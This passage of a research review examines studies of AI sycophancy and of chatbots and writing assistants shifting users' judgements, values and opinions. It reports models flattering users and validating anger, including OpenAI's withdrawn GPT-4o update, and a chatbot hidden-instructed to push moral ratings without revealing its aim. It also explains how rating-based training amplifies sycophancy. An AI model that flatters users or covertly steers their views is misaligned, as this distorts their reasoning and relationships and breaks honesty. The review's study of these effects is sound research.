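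The effects were larger for invented quarrels, probably because participants knew nothing about them beyond a short text and the reply. The third experiment is closer to ordinary use, but its model supported or criticised participants regardless of the facts. Some participants had presumably behaved well and had little to apologise for, so the critical model misled them by saying otherwise. The averages don't show how many participants this affected.

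### Does flattery hide the other person's view?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works by focusing people's attention on themselves. In an exploratory analysis, they found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. In earlier research, people who thought mainly about themselves tended to make less effort to put things right.

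However, the instruction to flatter changed the whole reply, including its verdict on who was right. People may have responded to that verdict, not to what the reply left out. To separate the two effects, researchers could test a reply that takes the user's side but also describes how the quarrel looked to the other person.

The experiments also compared flattery only with disapproval. When the researchers tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more self-righteous.

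Two of the same researchers, Cheng and Lee, also worked on a follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which added a neutral model for comparison. A second AI step removed approving language from the neutral model's replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the flattering model about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral model, nor were they worse at taking the other person's perspective.

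This is evidence against the proposed mechanism and suggests that much of the original effect may have come from the critical replies. It doesn't overturn the result on repair, because this experiment tested blame and perspective-taking, and people can be less willing to apologise without a change in either.

### A one-sided picture or a weaker commitment

Suppose Marta shouts at her brother for never visiting their father. She asks a chatbot about it, and it tells her that her anger was justified. Afterwards, she doesn't want to apologise. She may have a one-sided picture, in which her brother is lazy and wasn't much hurt. In that case her reasoning has suffered, but she still cares about him as much as before. Or she may know that she hurt him but no longer think she owes him anything, in which case her commitment to him has changed.

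Researchers could distinguish these by giving her the missing facts. If she learns that her brother has been working nights to pay for their father's care, and she then wants to apologise, the chatbot had distorted her understanding of the quarrel. If she believes his account and still sees no reason to make up, her commitment has probably weakened. A control group that read the same account without talking to a chatbot would show how many people respond this way anyway. Researchers could also ask her, before and after she talks to the chatbot, how much the relationship matters to her and what she would give up to keep it.

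Cheng and colleagues did not measure participants' view of the facts or their commitment to the friendship. They asked whether participants felt in the right, which is a moral judgement about one's own conduct, and about repair, where what a person should do depends on both the facts and the commitment. A one-sided picture of the quarrel is the simpler explanation, since a single conversation seems unlikely to undo a long friendship. The results also do not establish a lasting cognitive harm, because the researchers took their measurements once, straight after the conversation. They then told participants that the model's stance had been part of the experiment, so a later survey would no longer have measured the effect of flattery alone.

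The experiments also measured only what participants intended to do, and nobody sent the apology messages. A stronger study would recruit both people in a quarrel, have one of them consult the chatbot, and ask the other a week later whether an apology had arrived.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or critical model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. At the end, people with the flattering model were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family, but they didn't report spending less time with others.

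The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to comparison with the AI. People who used the neutral model felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives, but with the flattering model the gap was only 0.13. A friend who needs things explained may then seem like hard work. Lower satisfaction is closer to a change in commitment than anything in the earlier study, but someone can be less satisfied with friends and still feel bound to them.

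In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who talked to the flattering model were more likely to feel they had discussed their problem enough (d = 0.26). If they then don't raise it with a friend, they miss a chance to hear the other side.

### How training on ratings produces flattery

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences in two steps. First, raters compare pairs of replies to the same message, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Then the developers adjust the chatbot so that it produces more of the replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if raters lean slightly towards agreement. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this training.) In an idealised version of the second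 step, the new probability of each reply is

P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × exp(β × r)

where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly the training favours high scores.

Suppose that when a user is mistaken, raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user in 60% of comparisons. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and in the standard model of preferences this gives the agreeing reply a score about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 1.5). Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If the chatbot agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training, its odds were 0.25. With β = 1 they rise to 0.375, or a 27% chance of agreement. With β = 5 they rise to about 1.9, or 65%, so a mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the chatbot. If the chatbot had never agreed with mistaken users before training, its odds would stay at zero whatever the value of β.

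Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on ratings therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy. The study didn't cover quarrels, where raters have no correct answer to look up and so may favour agreement more strongly.

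Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, but they haven't tested this. In the quarrel experiments, people rated flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality.

Letting users choose a chatbot's style may not help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled models, and 55% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

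### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT users can rate replies to their own messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training used these ratings as an additional reward signal. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

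OpenAI had checked the update in three main ways that bear on sycophancy:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those that decided on a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judged this from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.
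- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update when the measurements looked good. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like being flattered. Training had also rewarded the model for some of the same clicks that the trial counted. Only the expert testers gave a warning that did not depend on users' approval.

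OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Fewer people must have used the new version, since not everyone used ChatGPT in those few days or got GPT-4o when they did.

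Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

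The company caught this case quickly because the change was sudden and extreme, but a steady, milder tendency is easier to miss. Cheng and colleagues tested a GPT-4o version from November 2024, months before the faulty update, and found that it also endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. Torres and Brooks had their delusional conversations in May 2025, after the rollback.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

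Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives newer figures for Claude alone. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

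The 9% can't be compared with the 2025 rates to show progress. Anthropic used a grader to check for behavior such as giving in under pressure or praising weak ideas, and counted every conversation about guidance. The earlier study counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected an action, and it used texts chosen partly because the user was in the wrong.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15%). They also told only their own side of the story, which makes it harder for any adviser to stay neutral.

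To reduce this, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations in which users push back in these ways and trained its next models on them. A second copy of Claude graded the replies, so the training didn't depend on whether users liked them. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

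Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement. It had also picked conversations in which earlier models had failed. If Opus 4.6 was one of those models, a new model would probably have done somewhat better by chance alone. Claude models did the grading, and they may miss the politely worded flattery that people also miss.

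In Anthropic's sample, about one in 570 conversations was a sycophantic conversation about relationships. That is a small share, but someone who returns to Claude after each argument with the same partner has many chances to get a sycophantic reply. Anthropic can see from the transcripts what Claude replied, but not whether the user later apologised.

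## Short conversations that move moral judgements and value priorities

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring values than Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiments did, but their results seem to conflict. In one, people's value priorities shifted when they talked to a chatbot that made no recommendations, but the shift faded within minutes. In the other, a chatbot with hidden instructions to change people's moral judgements did so, and the change lasted at least two weeks.

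### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) took 200 American adults through three phases. In each, participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Each request set the poster's own interests against ties to other people. One poster had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but his partner liked the city they lived in. Another, aged 23, paid half the rent at home and looked after a younger sibling with a learning disability, but had signed a lease two hours away.

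Only the second phase involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. Every conversation opened with the same prewritten question about what was worth considering. Participants then wrote their own messages and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

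The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the request. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of conversation. Comparing the two groups would not reveal any change in priorities caused by merely reading AI text, because that change would occur in both.

The questionnaire was the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz and colleagues based on his theory of values. Respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each one, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One portrait in a shorter questionnaire from the same family, reproduced by the German research institute GESIS, begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." Someone who identifies with this portrait probably values self-direction.

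The revised questionnaire has 57 portraits covering 19 narrow values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. Rahman and colleagues divided the portraits into three sets of 19, one for each phase, so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. With only one portrait per value in each phase, they could score broad groups of values but not single ones.

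Seven portraits in each set concern personal interests (openness to change and self-enhancement), and ten concern relations with others (conservation and self-transcendence). The main score is the average rating of the seven minus the average rating of the ten. Someone who averages 3.6 on the personal portraits and 4.0 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is about where participants started.

| Chatbot | Rise in personal focus after the conversation, compared with the control group | Effect size (d) |
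|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A participant's score would rise by 0.43 if they rated three of the seven personal portraits one step higher and left the rest unchanged. Most of the shift came from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement, which covers success and power. Their ratings of the portraits about caring for others hardly fell.

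In the third phase, which took only about six minutes, everyone advised on a new request without AI. The chatbot groups' scores fell back and now differed from the control group's by less than 0.1 points. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose score rose slowly throughout the experiment. With 50 people in each group, these differences have a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way, so a lasting shift of 0.2 points, about half the original one, could have gone undetected.

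### Why people moved towards personal interests

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' own leanings are responsible. Earlier studies have found that commercial chatbots' responses reflect values typical of Western, educated and rich populations, which put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. Even without recommending anything, a chatbot can write more about the career than about the partner.

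Even slight cues can change the priorities people report. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. In one, people with both a Western and a Chinese cultural background looked at ten pictures. Pictures of Western culture made them rate personal values as more important (d = 0.40), and pictures of Chinese culture did the same for social values (d = 0.43).

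However, the chatbot experiment didn't test whether the replies dwelt on ambition. Participants reused words and ideas from their own chatbot's replies in their advice, but how much they reused didn't explain how far their values moved. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text. People who spend longer on a stranger's dilemma and have to write about it may sympathise more with the stranger's ambitions, whoever they are talking to. A comparison group that discussed the request with another person for the same length of time would show whether the AI mattered.

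Participants' opinions of the chatbot were a poor guide to how far they shifted. Seven ratings, of qualities such as likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, together explained 7.5% of the differences between participants, which could easily be chance. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore probably have missed the shift.

Although the groups moved in the same direction, their members' value rankings did not become more alike, and neither did their advice. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same. By the third phase, people in the chatbot groups differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but not in which values they favoured.

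The researchers did not score which way the advice went, so it is unknown whether the people who talked to a chatbot were more likely to tell the poster to take the job. This matters because even a shift of a few minutes can have lasting consequences if someone makes a decision during it. Marta might accept the job while the chat is still open, and the contract would still bind her after her priorities had returned to normal. But participants were advising strangers, and people may hold on to their priorities more or less firmly when the decision is their own.

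### Moral judgements after five minutes of persuasion

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

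The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to change the participant's rating of each. For the other four, it made small talk about things like whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Each person served as their own control. Both chatbots ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

The participant's first rating of an act determined which way the persuading chatbot argued. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency by raising points such as the pressure the person was under or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it stressed harm and the neglect of duties. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and prohibited it from ever revealing which way it was pushing.

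Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the same eight acts again through an online link.

| Acts | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.735 to 1.576 right after the conversations and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later (their results section gives the last figure as 2.269). They conclude that the effect grew stronger, but their tests showed no significant difference between the ratings at those two times, in either direction.

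The published effect sizes also seem to be wrong. The published averages and standard deviations give a d of 0.95 for the stricter judgements, both right after and two weeks later. For the more lenient judgements, they give 0.58 and then 0.69. Teng and colleagues may have reported the standard deviations of participants' individual changes in place of d. Treating the published effect sizes as standard deviations closely reproduces the paper's p-values, including 0.008 for the stricter judgements after two weeks. If so, the higher figures at follow-up mean only that participants' changes varied more by then.

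The comparison with the small-talk acts seems to contain the same mistake. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.181 right after and 0.413 two weeks later, again suggesting that the effect grew. The test results published alongside them imply about 0.49 and 0.31, so it probably shrank. After two weeks the effect was barely significant (p = 0.043), with two outliers removed.

### Other explanations for the lasting change

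The new ratings lasted when participants answered from home, although the shift did not clearly grow. This counts against the explanation that they simply wanted to please the chatbot or the researchers, because the shift should then have been largest right after the conversation and faded later. But they may have remembered their last answer and repeated it to be consistent. They had also spent five minutes putting their reasons about those four acts into words, which would help them remember both the reasons and the rating, and they had no such practice with the other four acts.

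The chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, because it argued for leniency with those who had been strict and for strictness with those who had been lenient. Any long discussion of an act might also move people towards the middle, by bringing up considerations they had overlooked. The control conversations, which were small talk about cats, can't rule this out. A balanced discussion of the same act would be a better control.

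Moral judgements also vary without any persuasion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people the same six questions twice, about a week apart, each about whether someone should cause one death to save five people. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment mostly pushed ratings towards the middle, so regression to the mean would have looked like successful persuasion. Regression to the mean may also have affected the colonoscopy study.

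Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the small-talk acts that participants had first rated above 5 from those rated below it. Neither group's ratings had changed significantly right after the small talk, so chance variation doesn't explain the immediate effect, which is fairly well supported. Two weeks later, the high ratings of small-talk acts had fallen without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, so it is less clear how much of the change after two weeks was due to the chatbot.

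The claim that participants were unaware of the persuasion rests on indirect evidence. They rated the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk, but nobody asked them whether they had noticed it pushing them in one direction. People can notice an attempt to persuade them and still find the persuader likeable and convincing.

### Did the conversations change values?

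Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on eight particular acts, although their paper's title refers to "moral values". Someone can decide that a manager's favouritism was less serious than they thought and still care just as much about fairness. If the conversation had made fairness matter less to them, they should also have become more lenient about other unfair acts, but the experiment didn't test this.

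Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, they judged the act less immoral but wanted about as much punishment as before. Across all the acts, the chatbot's effect on punishment ratings was gone two weeks later. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions covered only immorality, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate judgement. Even so, a change that doesn't extend to a closely related question about the same act seems too narrow to count as a change in values.

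Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give another reason for caution. If people's verdicts on the same case change within a week for no reason, their values can't be determining those verdicts very firmly, so a changed verdict is weak evidence of a changed value. The paper's results therefore support a claim about "moral judgements", the term used in the title, but not one about "moral values".

### Why one change faded and the other lasted

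One obvious difference is that Teng and colleagues' chatbot had a goal, while Rahman and colleagues' did not. Deliberate attempts to change values can have lasting effects even without AI. In one study that Russo and colleagues describe, a 30-minute programme encouraged people to care more about others. Participants read evidence about the benefits of helping, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade other people. The effect was d = 0.53 immediately afterwards and 0.43 four weeks later.

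Russo and colleagues distinguish temporary change, in which a cue brings a value to mind for a while, from long-term change, in which a person builds a new way of seeing things, usually through gradual, repeated experience. The thinking-partner result fits the first kind. The five-minute argument about one act fits neither well, because it was too brief for gradual change but gave people reasons they could remember later.

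The two experiments also tested persistence in different ways. Teng and colleagues asked the same question about the same acts, so a participant who remembered the argument, or only the number, would appear to have changed lastingly. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits, so they could detect a shift only if it carried over to another situation. Their participants might well have repeated their earlier advice if asked again about the job offer, and the effect Teng and colleagues found might have vanished if they had asked about new acts.

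Neither sample is large enough to settle the matter. The result on stricter judgements comes from the 26 people who returned after two weeks and had seen the chatbot argue for strictness on at least one act. In samples that small, only large differences reach significance, so published effects tend to be exaggerated. Rahman and colleagues had more people and registered their plan in advance, but could still have missed a small lasting shift.

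The two results are compatible. An argument about a particular act can lastingly change a person's judgement of it, while a general shift in what seems important can disappear as soon as the subject changes.

### Why value change is hard to measure

Asking people about their values can change their answers. In another experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, people wrote about why values such as helpfulness and equality were or weren't important to them, and afterwards rated these values as more important. One explanation is that people rarely have to defend values that everyone around them shares, so they have few reasons ready and change their views more easily when they start looking for some. The control group's upward drift in the thinking-partner experiment may be a milder case of the same problem.

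Researchers can avoid repeating a question by using a different one, but then they must check that the two are equivalent. When Rahman and colleagues tested their three sets of portraits on 100 other people, average scores for openness to change and for self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points between sets, about as much as the shift they later found. They gave the sets in different orders and corrected for the differences, but in a simple before-and-after comparison, a difference between the questions could have been mistaken for a change in people's values.

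The timing of the questionnaire also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that people were more focused on themselves right after the conversation but not at the end of the experiment, so measuring only once would have missed either the shift or the fact that it faded. Both experiments also involved less than an hour of conversation, so they can't show whether these small shifts would fade each time or add up in someone who talks to a chatbot about personal decisions every day.

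Even a large and lasting change would not count as a value harm if people endorsed it after learning how it came about. For example, someone who had never considered the pressure on the manager might still prefer the new, more lenient rating after learning about the chatbot's instructions.

Rahman and colleagues told participants at the end that the study was about changes in their values, but did not ask them to fill in the questionnaire again. In a future experiment, researchers could show people which way they had moved and what the chatbot's instructions were, then let them revise their answers. Some people might go back to their old answer just to prove their independence, and others might keep the new one to avoid looking easily led. Asking again a few weeks later, without reminding them of either answer, would help separate these reactions from what people think.

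## Writing assistants that favour one side, and their effect on many writers at once

Email programs and word processors now suggest the next few words as people type. If the suggestions favour one side of an issue, they may change what people write and then what they think, even though the assistant never argues with them. Most research on this builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*.

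Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3 in grey whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favourable to social media for half of these people and critical of it for the other half.

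The posts moved towards the assistant's side by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Convenience explains some of this shift, since people who finished quickly were affected most. But people who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as far as the quickest writers, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant.

Afterwards, participants answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Since the two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions, having an assistant can't by itself explain the result.

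Few people noticed the slant. Among those whose view matched the assistant's, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

### Other topics, and warnings that did not help

Jakesch and colleagues had tested a mild subject, social media, and had not asked for people's opinions beforehand. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. They report that opinions again moved towards the assistant's side.

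*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who used it shifted towards its side, while those of the control group did not shift.

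According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people without it, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes) with 3 for "not sure". That could mean everyone moved about half a step, or about half the group moved a whole step. Roughly three-quarters of the people with the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

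The assistant also had more influence than the list of arguments, so the information in its suggestions can't fully explain its effect. But the comparison doesn't prove that writing made the difference, because people can skim a list and forget it, whereas a suggestion appears mid-sentence, just when they are looking for something to say.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The researchers could have missed a modest benefit, because the 1,097 participants were split into several groups.

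Telling participants afterwards that the assistant had been biased is a rough test of whether this is a value harm. The warned participants still reported the shifted opinion, so they may have endorsed it. But most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and people who believe they weren't influenced have no reason to correct their opinions.

The experiments also measured attitudes to single issues, not value priorities. Dolan notes that they measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether the new opinions would last a month.

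### How a suggestion could change an opinion

The lead researcher, Sterling Williams-Ceci, gave Dolan three possible explanations. Suppose someone with mixed feelings about standardised tests has just written a paragraph defending them.

- **Cognitive dissonance:** the paragraph and the mixed feelings don't fit together, which is uncomfortable, so the writer adjusts the opinion to match the paragraph.
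- **Self-perception:** the writer never had a firm opinion, and works out what they think from what they have written.
- **Biased scanning:** the arguments for tests are fresh in the writer's mind when the survey asks for an opinion, and the arguments against them are not.

The first two explanations depend on what people write, while the third, biased scanning, requires only that they think about one side. About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This seems to support biased scanning, but people who reject a suggestion may still write something similar in their own words.

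These accounts also imply different kinds of damage. If biased scanning is right, the writer's reasoning has suffered because it left out one side's arguments, and reading them might repair it. If self-perception is right, the writer has mistaken the assistant's opinion for their own, and reading more arguments wouldn't reveal the mistake.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. They replayed each session, pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits but kept accepting critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful tone and spent much of the session arguing against its points, so its suggestions still determined what that person wrote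 about.

Writers usually pause to think about what to say next. People using the assistant said that when a suggestion appeared a second or two into each pause, they instead read it and considered whether they agreed. They felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas they were offered.

The researchers then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and took up 14.5% of people's final texts. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that someone wrote about it. The odds were still 65% higher when the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves.

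The last two figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever people had already written, so someone who brought up addiction would see suggestions about addiction. Comparing the two assistants avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms and people with the favourable one wrote more about benefits, so the suggestions affected what people considered. As Bhat and colleagues acknowledge, it is still a conjecture that this in turn changed people's opinions.

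### How AI help changes the way writers come across

Writing assistants can also influence people who never use them, through what those people read. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK. The assistants were ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, with no instruction to favour any side.

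In the main study, 1,501 people each responded to three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then used either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write its own version, which the writer edited until it reflected their view. Other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, since few people would send an AI version they liked less.

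| What readers inferred | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Informative text | +23.4 points out of 100 |
| Optimistic writer | +9.6 points |
| Confident writer | +7.8 points |
| Extreme political opinion | +4.5 points |
| Angry writer | −3.7 points |
| Higher level of education | odds × 5.3 |
| Higher income | odds × 4.4 |
| Native English speaker | odds × 4.1 |

The changes were smaller when the model had the writer's full paragraph, but did not disappear. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way.

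These figures compare the AI version with what people wrote unaided, which may not best express what they think. Someone with a firm opinion can write a hesitant paragraph about it. In that case a more confident version would be more accurate, even though it counts as a distortion in the study.

Writers preferred the AI text to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own version, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly.

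Yet when asked in general terms, most writers objected to AI making their politics seem more extreme. To test whether they had overlooked this effect, Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about it. The warnings changed neither how often people edited the text nor how often they preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a general warning doesn't show whether a given paragraph overstates a writer's view, so many may have assumed that theirs was fine.

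Another explanation is that the clarity and confidence writers like are hard to separate from the exaggeration they dislike. The researchers generated several AI paragraphs for each writer and picked the one that a separate model predicted would stay closest to the writer's position. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but the text also seemed less clear and less confident, and writers preferred the AI text in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that made its assistant more faithful in this way could lose users to a competitor.

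Readers' behaviour changed as well. In a game with real money, they could send up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times the amount and might return some. They sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across. But AI changed weak paragraphs most, so readers may have been responding to better writing rather than to the distorted image of the writer.

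### Do people's views converge, or only their texts?

In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers' impressions of different writers became more alike on most measures. AI made hesitant writers seem far more confident but hardly changed those who already seemed sure of themselves. The study didn't test whether the writers became more confident.

A smaller experiment found a similar narrowing of differences between cultures. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some had suggestions from GPT-4o, which the researchers had not told to favour any culture. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza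 or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

With AI suggestions, the Indian and American texts became more similar, and Indian writers moved further towards the Americans' unaided style than Americans moved towards theirs. A program trained to tell the two nationalities' emails apart was right 83% of the time when they were written without AI and 60% when they were written with it. Someone writing alone about the Hindu festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, while someone writing with AI described a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Better grammar doesn't explain the change, since AI reduced errors by about as much for writers in both countries.

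The statistics look more certain than they are. For their main comparison, the researchers paired essays from the two countries and tested 6,960 pairs as if they were independent, but the pairs came from only 118 people. The direction of the effect is plausible, but it needs confirming in a larger study.

The experiment also does not show that anyone's tastes changed. About one in eight Indian participants chose Christmas when writing without AI, and about one in seven did with it. Three essays written with AI named sushi as a favourite food, and none written without it did, but this could be chance, or people may have accepted a suggestion to get on with the task. After writing, participants filled in a short questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values, but the researchers used it to check that Indians and Americans differed. Comparing the answers of those who wrote with AI and those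 who wrote without it would have tested more directly for a change in values, though with so few participants it could have detected only a large change.

The evidence that writing assistants make texts more alike is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make writers think more alike. Opinions shifted in Jakesch and Williams-Ceci's experiments, but a group's opinions can shift without its members becoming more alike, as happened in Rahman and colleagues' thinking-partner experiment.

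### Why a small shift in one direction matters

A shift in opinion can change a collective decision without making people more alike. Suppose opinions on a yes-or-no question follow a bell curve, with half the population on each side. If everyone moves towards "yes" by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.1), a small change for each person, about four people in every hundred switch to "yes" and the split becomes about 54 to 46.

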